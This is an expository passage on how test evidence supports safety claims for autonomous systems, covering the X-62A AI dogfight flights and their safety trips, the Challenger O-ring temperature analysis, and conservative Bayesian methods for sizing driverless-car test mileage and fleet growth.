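Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations behind that record had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. The developers added one before the agents flew a real aircraft. A pilot who can ignore the strength of the wings can turn more tightly, so the simulated wins were weak evidence about combat in a real F-16.

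DARPA skipped its planned next phase, tests on small-scale aircraft, and went straight to the X-62A in December 2022, with agents from four developers and a safety pilot on board, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, acknowledged some differences between the flights and the simulations, the Australian magazine ADBR reported. One developer, Shield AI, found that its agent closed on the other aircraft too aggressively, then corrected the training, according to the company's *Autonomy for the World*.

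Skipping a step was tolerable because the agents flew inside limits they could not change. The aircraft's "safety trips", a system proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, who called the agents "completely unproven robots", told The Air Current that the team had not changed this system and that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

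The programme flew 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. In September the X-62A met a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to offensive ones, then to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. (Air & Space Forces Magazine puts all 21 flights before the dogfights, while Kohler's account seems to include them.)

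The War Zone's report, *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, adds that nobody recorded a violation of the training rules, which cover safety and permitted use of weapons. This is encouraging, but neither result shows how often the agents would have broken a limit on their own. Kohler's release gives no count of safety trips. That count would be more useful than the number of times a pilot used the switch, because a trip disconnects the agent before the pilot has to act.

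### When the software changes between steps

The system changed throughout the 21 flights, so they don't count as 21 trials of the same system. The War Zone reports nearly daily reprogramming, and Aerospace America reports that engineers often changed the software overnight and loaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. The crews also switched between different developers' agents. On average, the programme changed almost 5,000 lines of code per flight.

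Suppose one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without breaking a rule. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 13% per flight at 95% confidence. If instead a new version flew each time, and earlier flights were no evidence about it, each version would have one clean flight and an upper bound of 95%. The appropriate bound is somewhere between these, since most changes probably left most of the behaviour alone, but we can't tell where from the flight count.

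Changing the software also undermines the comparison that each step depends on. In flutter testing, engineers fly the same wing at 400 and 420 knots, so they can attribute the difference in damping to speed, which they could not do if they had replaced the wing between flights. Similarly, a team that changes an agent between manoeuvres cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the manoeuvre or the new software. The team could first repeat some earlier manoeuvres with the new version, or keep one version for a whole sequence and save changes for the next.

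Even if the agent never changed, it could fail between two tested points, and nobody can say how large a step it is for a learned agent to go from a defensive turn to a nose-to-nose pass. The programme sensibly ordered its manoeuvres from less to more dangerous for the people in the aircraft, which limited the harm a surprise could do. But good behaviour in one manoeuvre did not necessarily predict good behaviour in the next.

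The safety trips stayed the same across flights and agents, so evidence about them could accumulate. This is the better argument for the programme's fast pace. The Air Force Research Laboratory's team could revise an agent and fly it again within hours, and its members credited the trips for this. But the argument covers only dangers that the trips detect, and an agent could make a bad tactical decision while staying within every speed and load limit.

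James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, said in the video covered by The War Zone that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

### Later flights

In September 2024 engineers used the X-62A to test a different kind of enforced limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that adjusts a pilot's commands when necessary and otherwise leaves the pilot in control. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from the aircraft's present state. Let h be the distance to the nearest limit, positive while the aircraft is within bounds, and h_b the same for a smaller region in which the backup manoeuvre can keep the aircraft indefinitely. The software calculates

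h_I = min{ h_b at the end of the manoeuvre, smallest h during the manoeuvre }.

When h_I is well above zero, the aircraft still has a safe way out, and the software passes the pilot's command through unchanged. As h_I approaches zero, the software mixes in more of the backup command until the backup takes over completely. The mathematical safety guarantee applies to an aircraft that behaves like the software's model, which is itself a projection.

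The flight tests checked that projection in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and, in some scenarios, deliberately tried to break limits on load, altitude and position. The software kept the aircraft within the limits every time. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of flying, 14 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19% at 95% confidence. The tests also did not include an AI pilot, although the software's designers intend it for AI as well.

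*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) argues for adjusting commands in this way during tests, because the most valuable data lie near the limits and a disconnection ends the trial. As with a safety driver, the drawback is that once the guardrail alters a command, the record no longer shows what the agent alone would have done.

In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that dodge simulated missiles. The best of "dozens" of agents advanced from simple simulations to detailed ones, and at least five reached about six live flights, according to Aerospace America. The crews flew more than 100 test points, according to Defence Industry Europe. In one of them, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew from their seats. Participants concluded that the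 training had transferred to real flight, and for the most part the agents did roll and weave as expected. But no fighter pilot would choose to turn that way, so at least some people would not have predicted it. Whether the turn counts against the method depends on what the team had agreed, before take-off, to count as a failure.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier X-62A tests had used no real-world sensors or uncooperative adversaries. The school addressed the first gap in April 2026, when an agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). That month the school also tested stricter safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts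 in eight flights but not the number of attempts.

### Challenger

NASA took a far larger step, with no intermediate measurements, when it launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. Each flight had six of these joints, each with a primary ring and a secondary ring behind it. Engineers had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 earlier flights, with joint temperatures from 53°F to 81°F. The forecast for Challenger was about 31°F, which was 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, while all the earlier flights together spanned only 28 degrees.

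On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's management withdrew the advice. During the discussion, the participants compared the temperatures of the seven flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage: 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest of these flights each had two damaged primary rings, so temperature did not seem to matter much.

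Including the 16 flights without damage shows a link between low temperature and damage, because all 16 took place at 66°F or above. All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 above it.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a curve to all 23 flights. If p is the chance that a given primary ring suffers damage and t is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their curve is

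ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × t.

At 31°F this gives p = 0.82, or about five damaged rings out of six. A much cruder curve fits the same flights about equally well. It has one damage rate for all temperatures below 65°F, where 5 of 24 rings were damaged, and another for all temperatures above, where 4 of 114 were. The record is 1.8 times as probable under this cruder curve, but the curve has the advantage that its dividing line was chosen after looking at the data. The table compares the two curves and gives 90% intervals for the first, calculated with a standard approximation.

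| Joint temperature | Expected damaged rings, 1989 curve | 90% interval | Expected damaged rings, two-level curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 53°F | 1.6 | 0.7 to 3.0 | 1.25 |
| 31°F | 4.9 | 1.4 to 5.9 | 1.25 |

The curves nearly agree at the temperatures of the actual flights but differ by a factor of four at 31°F. The second curve's prediction there falls outside the first curve's interval, even though that interval is very wide, because the interval accounts for error in the first curve's slope and height but not in its shape. No further analysis of the 23 flights could have settled which curve to use at 31°F. Knowledge of the material helps more. Rubber stiffens and seals less well as it cools, so there was little reason to expect the damage to level off at 65°F.

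Both curves support the same decision. Even the two-level curve gives a 75% chance of at least one damaged primary ring if the rings fail independently, whereas only 16% of the flights above 65°F had any damage. Dalal and his colleagues also estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure, which requires the secondary ring to fail too, as at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. They had very little data on secondary rings, so the 13% is much less certain than the finding that cold raises the risk. They also knew after the accident which variable to study, but the flight temperatures and damage records were available on the evening before the launch.

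Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

NASA had treated its earlier safe returns as a margin of safety. All seven flights with damaged rings had returned, but seven safe returns are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate of up to 35% among flights with damage. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, described another mistake in his 1986 appendix to its report. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because tests had shown that a ring would fail only when cut through a full radius. Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed, and the designers had not expected the rings to erode at all.

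A flutter team that measured damping well below its prediction would stop testing, even if the aircraft had landed safely. The shuttle program got a comparable result from its second flight, in November 1981, when engineers found erosion on a primary O-ring. The design prediction of no erosion was already wrong at 70°F, but NASA continued to fly.

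## Self-driving cars: how many test miles prior evidence can replace

A flutter team can measure damping before the vibration becomes dangerous, but nobody has an equally trustworthy early sign of how often a driverless car will kill someone. Assessors who want direct evidence must therefore count deaths over a very large number of miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how many miles that would take.

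In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal accident before its makers could claim, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. This figure comes from the rule of three, which gives a distance of 3/p, where p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

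This calculation treats a carefully verified car and a hastily built one alike, because it uses only the miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) also took into account what an assessor knows beforehand, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They found that 69 million miles without a death are enough if the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

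### How prior confidence reduces the mileage

They used conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which doesn't require a complete prior distribution. The assessor has to defend only one belief, that with probability θ the car's true fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that belief, and CBI finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the assessor's claim that the rate is no higher than p.

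A car with fatality rate x completes n miles without a death with probability (1 − x)^n. The least favourable prior places all of θ exactly at ε, because a car at ε is less likely to complete the miles than a safer one, so the clean record does the least to support it. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies somewhere above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the least favourable prior has none there. It places all of it just above p, where a car that fails the requirement has the best chance of passing the test anyway. Only two possible cars are left, and Bayes' rule gives a posterior confidence of

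θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Zhao and colleagues prove that no prior consistent with the assessor's belief gives a lower figure. The proof assumes that the fatality rate is constant and that events in each mile are independent of those in every other. The claim must also be weaker than the goal (p > ε). If it is stricter, the guaranteed confidence is zero however far the cars drive, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that the rate is below ε.

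Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

The table applies this formula with ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate. The last column uses a longer version, which Zhao and colleagues derive for records that include deaths.

| Prior confidence θ that the car meets the goal | Miles needed with no death | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
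| 95% | none | 1.49 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 80% | 144 million | 1.63 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

With 50% prior confidence, CBI saves only about 2 million miles over RAND's figure. The assessor starts with even odds and so needs evidence that favours the good car by 19 to 1. RAND's test is almost the same, since it requires a record that a car at the human rate would achieve only one time in 20. Below about 50% prior confidence, CBI requires more miles than RAND does. At 95% it requires none, because the assessor already has the required confidence.

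RAND's 275 million miles and CBI's 69 million miles support different statements, though, because RAND's 95% is a classical confidence level and CBI's is a posterior confidence.

The table also shows that moderate mileage adds little confidence. Twenty million miles without a death, roughly the distance Waymo had driven autonomously by 2020, would raise a prior confidence of 90% to about 92%.

The number of test miles required depends much less on the level of the goal than on the assessor's confidence that the car meets it. At 90% confidence, lowering the goal from a hundred times safer than human drivers to ten times safer raises the requirement only from 69 to 76 million miles. If the easier goal lets the assessor justify 92% confidence, the requirement falls to 51 million. A developer may therefore gain more from a modest goal backed by good evidence than from an ambitious one backed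 by weak evidence. This stops being true when the goal is close to the claim. With θ = 0.9, CBI needs more miles than RAND's method for any claim less than about a third above ε.

Less demanding uses need far fewer test miles. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles in restricted industrial or agricultural areas, where one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicles meet a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles, about 830 miles without a failure would be enough, compared with about 3,000 by RAND's method.

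### After one death

Suppose that a car kills someone and investigators find no fault to correct. The company attributes the death to bad luck, keeps its prior belief, and asks to continue testing until it can make the same claim. With θ = 0.9, it would need 1.56 billion miles in total, more than 22 times as many as it would have needed without the death. A classical test that allows for one death needs about 435 million. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the company would need 3.88 billion miles after one death. A uniform prior, which treats all fatality rates as equally likely, would require 1.15 billion for the same claim.

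The requirement rises so steeply because a death changes the least favourable prior. Before any deaths, the worst assumption about a car that meets its goal is that it only just meets it. After a death, the worst assumption is that such a car would be almost perfectly safe, because the death is then strong evidence that the tested car does not meet the goal. To limit that assumption, the assessor has to state a lowest possible fatality rate. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ per mile as an illustration, because a tyre or an engine can fail catastrophically even if the software is perfect.

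The floor has no effect when there are no deaths, but once there are, it matters more than the prior confidence θ. In the last column of the table, lowering θ from 95% to 10% adds only about a third to the mileage. Raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would cut the 1.56 billion miles to 0.92 billion, and without a floor, no distance would be enough. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile means one death in more than 300 years of all their driving. An assessor could probably use records of mechanical failures to justify a higher floor, and should do so before the first death, when nobody knows whom the choice will favour.

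### Where the prior confidence could come from

θ = 0.9 saves about 200 million miles, so the evidence for it has to be worth about as much as those miles. It also has to be separate from them, since an assessor who bases θ on early road tests and then includes the same tests in n has counted them twice.

Zhao and colleagues put most weight on verification. The machine-learning driving software is too complex to prove correct, but engineers can use conventional methods to check a simple, non-learning safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car when something goes wrong. A verified subsystem supports a high θ only for dangers that it detects and that stopping would remove. It doesn't help when the car fails to detect a pedestrian, and it may make matters worse by stopping the car on trolley tracks.

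Simulation could supply some of the confidence too. Even if each of the 10 billion miles that Waymo had simulated by 2020 counted as a real mile without a death, they would fall short of the 27.5 billion needed to show the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ by the rule of three. They would also have to be realistic. Say the assessor is 80% sure that the simulator reproduces the situations in which people die. If it does, the results convince the assessor completely that the car meets its goal. If it doesn't, the assessor is back at 50%. Then

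θ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

With 60% trust in the simulator, θ would be 0.8 and the required mileage would double. The assessor now has to justify the 80%, and can do that only by comparing the simulator with real driving, including rare events, which have the least data for comparison.

On a closed track, a developer can stage dangerous situations repeatedly. After 10,000 staged pedestrian crossings without a collision, the rule of three puts the collision rate below 0.03% per crossing. If a car meets such a crossing once in 1,000 miles of ordinary driving, the upper limit is three collisions per 10 million miles, about 27 times the human rate of fatal accidents. Not every collision is fatal, but pedestrians are only one of many hazards. Track tests can therefore reveal an unsafe car quickly, but they fall far short of showing that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver.

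A developer can also point to the record of comparable systems. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of systems that passed similar checks proved free of safety faults after extensive use. By the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2), which Littlewood and Strigini applied to a run of successful projects, eight successes out of eight would justify 90% confidence that the new system is free of such faults. But driverless cars have no such history. To count as a success, each of the eight earlier cars would have to have shown that it met the same goal, which would take 27.5 billion miles per car.

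Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, recommend formal methods for questioning experts, like those nuclear risk assessors have used to turn test results, engineering evidence and experience into probabilities. They don't expect such methods to find one correct value, and advise assessors to try every value that seems defensible. In this case, an assessor who can say only that θ lies between 80% and 95% might need anywhere from 144 million test miles to none.

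A company that cannot show from its mileage that its car is as safe as a human driver can use θ to reduce the miles required, but it then has to show by other means that the car is probably a hundred times safer. A regulator who accepts a θ of 90% without grounds has waived three quarters of the test miles.

### Convenient priors and pessimistic ones

Like Bishop and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues object to complete priors chosen for mathematical convenience. They add that the conclusion depends heavily on such a prior when there are few or no failures.

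An exponential distribution, a common choice for an unknown rate, can turn moderate confidence into near certainty. It has one parameter, so a single belief determines it. Suppose the assessor chooses the curve that puts 90% of the probability at or below the goal ε. The probability of a rate above ε is then 10%, above 2ε it is 1%, and above 3ε it is 0.1%. The human rate is 100ε, so the probability that the car is worse than a human driver is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The assessor claimed to be only 90% sure of the goal, but the shape of the curve makes them almost certain, before the car has driven a mile, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. CBI starts from the same 90% but assumes that the other 10% lies entirely above the human rate.

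In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) treat the least favourable prior as a possibility that the evidence has not excluded, rather than as the assessor's own beliefs. Nobody would actually believe this prior, because a real assessor who is 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than people would surely give some of the remaining probability to its being fifty or ten times safer. An assessor who finds the prior absurd can add the reason as a further constraint. For example, if the assessor can also defend 93% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the requirement drops from 69 to 34 million miles.

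CBI thus turns a disagreement about safety into one about a stated number, which critics can challenge. The criticism that CBI is too pessimistic is more convincing after a death. If the assessor knew that a car meeting its goal would have a rate of exactly ε, one death would raise the requirement to about 500 million miles. The other billion or so miles come from the possibility that a car meeting its goal is far safer than the goal requires. It seems odd to require more test miles because the car might have been nearly perfect.

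CBI can also be too optimistic if an assessor reuses its result for another purpose. The prior that gives the least confidence in a limit places the remaining probability just above that limit, where a car is barely more dangerous than a human driver. An estimate of expected deaths also has to allow for much more dangerous cars. After 10 million miles without a death and with θ = 0.9, the prior used above implies an expected rate of about 1.1 deaths per billion miles, while the worst-case prior for the expected rate gives about 4. Zhao and colleagues warn that each question needs its own worst-case prior, and that using one chosen for another question always errs towards optimism.

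### When one mile depends on another

All of these figures assume that each mile is an independent trial, but real failures may cluster. A sudden change in driving conditions can lead a car into several mistakes in a row, and software with a corrupted internal state may keep failing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend CBI to cases where the assessor suspects such clustering. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that a failure is immediately followed by another. Trials are independent when λ equals x, and failures cluster when λ is larger.

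At the extreme of λ = 1, the outcome of the first mile determines the outcome of every other mile. A car with a fatality rate just above the human one would complete any distance without a death with probability 1 − x, or 99.999999%, so a clean record of 100 million miles would be no more informative than a clean record of one mile. This is implausible for a car if taken literally, but it also represents more ordinary problems, such as easy test routes or a recording system that misses failures, which would produce a long clean record whether or not the car is safe.

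Let φ be the assessor's prior probability that failures cluster, and assume it is no larger than 1 − θ. The least favourable prior then takes φ from the unsafe car with independent miles and gives it to an unsafe car with λ = 1. Leaving aside the possibility that failures repel each other, which hardly affects the result, the guaranteed confidence after n clean miles becomes approximately

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + φ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)^n].

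The term φ doesn't shrink as the miles accumulate. For the car with θ = 0.9, a suspicion of 1% raises the requirement from 69 million to about 82 million miles. With a suspicion of 5%, confidence never reaches 95%. At 10%, all of the assessor's doubt is assigned to the unsafe car with λ = 1, so testing doesn't raise confidence at all.

With φ = 1%, the guaranteed confidence peaks at almost 99% near 650 million miles, then declines, falling below 95% again after about 14 billion. By then, we would expect a car that only just meets the goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ to have had a fatal accident, so such a long clean record begins to look suspicious. Salako and Zhao find the same pattern in their own example of a driverless car. They also find that a few failures can eventually allow more confidence than none, because a failure followed by a very long clean run rules out λ = 1, though reaching that point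 can take a great deal more driving.

The decline matters little in practice, since no developer is about to test one version of a car over 14 billion miles. The ceiling on confidence matters much more, because it applies from the start and a doubt of a few per cent is easy to justify. More of the same driving will not remove that doubt, but checks on the recording system and deliberately varied routes might. Salako and Zhao similarly advise assessors to secure such evidence before they begin a long test. If φ is small enough, assuming independence barely changes the results. But in a related analysis of a nuclear plant's protection system, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that this assumption could make an assessment extremely optimistic.

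### When the log omits the type of failure

Field records may also count failures without distinguishing their types. In their August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). If these failures have probabilities P and Q per decision, the overall failure probability is P + Q. A detailed log records the number of each type, whereas a coarse log records only the total.

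The assessor is again 90% confident that P + Q is no more than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and also assumes that neither P nor Q can be below 10⁻¹⁵. If the monitor never fails, the type of log makes no difference. If it makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10¹³ further decisions without a failure to restore 95% confidence in the claim that the clean record had supported. With only the coarse log, the calculation requires roughly a thousandth as many.

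Knowing more about an error can make the requirement stricter, strange as that seems. Suppose the error was a false negative. The assessor believes that a good monitor rarely fails, but has specified almost nothing about how its failures divide between false positives and false negatives. They might nearly all be false positives, with Q as low as 10⁻¹⁵. A good monitor of that kind would practically never make this error, so the error is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor with a coarse log knows only that some failure occurred, which is much less surprising, and the calculation leaves out the worse possibility.

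CBI's guarantee applies only to the data and model used. If a log doesn't record the type of a failure, CBI gives the lowest confidence for an unspecified failure, which can be well above the lowest confidence for a false negative. Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and reporting the lowest. For two failures of unknown type, there are three combinations to check. They make a similar point about an earlier comparison by Popov, in which CBI sometimes gave less cautious results than a model that distinguished between a car's operating modes. They think CBI's results would have been the more cautious if it had included the modes.

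The factor of a thousand comes from an extreme case, though, in which the error follows 900 billion correct decisions and the claim is within 1% of the engineering goal. That close to the goal, small differences between priors have large effects. If the error instead follows 69 million correct decisions, and the claim is the weaker 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formulas require about 1.57 billion decisions in total when the type is known and 1.49 billion when it isn't. For claims like that, not knowing the type hardly matters as long as the assessor can defend a minimum rate for each type of failure. If the assessor can defend a minimum only for the two types combined, a single failure of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no later record can restore it.

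The type is hard to record when the monitor intervenes. Analysts can usually see afterwards whether an allowed manoeuvre was dangerous, but when the monitor prevents a manoeuvre, they have to reconstruct what would have happened, often by simulating the car and the responses of other road users. Salako and Muhammad treat the resulting labels as correct in their analysis, although they acknowledge that such reconstructions depend on a model and may not be definitive. A count of false positives from field data is therefore partly a projection.

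## Driverless fleets: deciding how fast to grow

A developer needs a large fleet to drive tens of millions of test miles, but can't justify a large fleet without the evidence from those miles. Companies usually start with a few cars and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. In their 2022 paper, Bishop and colleagues calculate how much confidence is justified at each stage of such a roll-out. They assess whether the fleet will get through a limited period, such as the next year, without a mishap, rather than whether a car is safe enough for its whole life. The assessor chooses what counts as a mishap, such as a fatal crash or any serious one.

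A hypothetical case from Strigini (2025) shows why a small start helps. Suppose that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in a hundred. Someone who boards a new model without knowing its kind takes a risk of about one in a thousand, almost all from the bad models. But a bad model has only a 5% chance of completing 300 flights without an accident. After a new model completes 300 flights without one, the risk on the next flight is about one in 18,000.

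### The confidence horizon

The assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap, however long it runs. This claim doesn't cover physical breakdowns or reckless human drivers. With probability 1 − P, the system has such a fault and some unknown chance q of a mishap on each trip. The assessor doesn't have to estimate q, because the method, a form of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), uses whichever value gives the least confidence.

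Suppose that the fleet has made T trips without a mishap. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would have managed this, so x = (1 − q)^T. If the fleet now makes another k × T trips, a faulty system gets through the past and future trips together with probability x^(k+1). By Bayes' rule, the probability of no mishap on the future trips, given the clean record, is

[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

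The guaranteed confidence is the smallest value of this expression over all x between 0 and 1. Spreading the doubt over several values of q cannot lower this minimum, because the result would be a weighted average of the results for single values.

For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the minimum is at x = 0.69, where the expression is

(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.108) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) = 0.94.

The worst case is a system that had a 69% chance of avoiding a mishap so far but has only a 16% chance of avoiding one over a future period five times as long. A much more dangerous system would probably have had a mishap already, and a much safer one would probably get through the future trips.

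The *confidence horizon* is the amount of future use for which the required confidence holds. The table, taken from a longer one by Bishop and colleagues, shows how large P must be for different horizons.

| Horizon as a multiple of past use (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
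| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

If a regulator requires 95% confidence, P = 0.9 supports a horizon three times as long as the past record, and a horizon five times as long as the record needs P of about 0.92. At P = 0.95 the horizon has no limit, because the assessor was confident enough before the first trip. The clean record adds most when P is well below the required confidence, but then the horizon is short. With P = 0.5, a thousand clean trips support 95% confidence for only the next 200.

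Predictions over long horizons therefore depend mostly on P. An observer who treats all failure rates as equally likely, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, would give a clean period only a one-in-six chance of continuing for five times as long again. A developer who claims P = 0.92 raises that chance to 95%, and has to argue that only about one system in twelve with similar evidence would contain a dangerous design fault.

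Past projects give reason for caution. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, with a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. A later paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how wrong an assessment made before operation can be.

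### From vehicle-months to calendar months

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months, without a mishap. With P = 0.92, the horizon is 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up. If the company instead starts production and adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use it up in about ten months.

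The company can soften this drop by phasing production. If it adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The lowest point comes five or six months into production, because by then much of the horizon falls in the second year, when production is planned to be faster. Phasing leaves the company with 84 fewer vehicles at the end of the first year.

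When a fleet grows at a constant rate from zero, its total use rises with the square of the elapsed time t. The horizon h in calendar time therefore satisfies

(t + h)² = (k + 1) × t², which gives h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t.

For k = 5, the horizon is 1.45 times t, so a year without a mishap supports about 17 more months. If the company quadruples its production rate after five years, the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and does not recover until about year eight. A regulator should therefore base the horizon on the company's production plan, because using the present fleet size will overstate it.

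Bishop and colleagues follow their example until the horizon covers all the fleet's remaining use, which they say happens early in its life. But by their figures this takes roughly 13 years, and by then the company has built about three quarters of the vehicles. Assurance about the whole fleet therefore comes too late to inform most decisions about its size.

The production rate does not appear in the formula for h, so the horizon in calendar time is the same at ten vehicles a month as at a thousand. With P = 0.92, the chance of any mishap under the model is at most 8% over any length of use. A regulator who could accept that risk would have no reason in this model to limit growth.

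Slow growth also reduces the number of further mishaps while a fault is being fixed. The calculation omits this benefit because it covers only the chance of having any mishap, not the number of mishaps. Suppose a fault causes one mishap per 1,000 vehicle-months. A fleet growing by ten vehicles a month reaches 1,000 vehicle-months with 141 vehicles on the road, and one growing by 100 a month reaches it with 447. If the first mishap happens at that point and engineers need three months to fix the fault while production continues, the expected number of further mishaps is about 0.5 for the slower fleet and 1.8 for the faster one. The FAA had this problem with the fast-growing 737 fleet. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that an assessor who cares about the number of accidents needs a different calculation.

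### Why a learned driver needs a weaker assumption

There is plausibly a real chance that a self-driving truck in an open-cast mine has zero faults, because its surroundings are simple and a safety monitor may need only to detect an obstacle with a laser and brake. Bishop and colleagues don't make that claim for cars sold to the public. Such cars rely on machine learning in traffic too varied for engineers to check every response. A simple monitor can't recognise every danger there, and braking doesn't always resolve the danger.

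For these cars they relax the assumption. P becomes the probability that the mishap rate is below some very low limit, and the formula still works as an approximation while the fleet is so small that a car at the limit would hardly ever have a mishap. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a test car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence for the test period, which allows k = 3. The company runs one car for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. If there are no accidents, it has 13 clean vehicle-months and a horizon of 39 more, which nine cars will use up in 4.3 months. At 10,000 kilometres per car per month, that horizon is 390,000 kilometres, over which a car exactly at the limit would have only a 0.4% chance of an accident.

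The approximation does not hold for a large fleet. A thousand such cars would drive ten million kilometres a month, and if their accident rate were at the limit, they would have about a 10% chance of an accident in that time. Since the assessor has given no reason to think the rate is lower than the limit, the guaranteed confidence in an accident-free month could never rise above about 90%, even after years without an accident. The developer would have to justify a lower limit with other evidence, such as further simulation and verification.

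Under the zero-fault version, a single mishap proves that the system has a fault and reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres is alarming when the target is one per 100 million kilometres. But a car that exactly meets that target has a 10% chance of an accident within its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million. An accident at that stage may be bad luck or may mean that the car is ten times worse than required, and the horizon method cannot distinguish between the two. The longer CBI formula for records with deaths can distinguish between them, but it requires many more miles.

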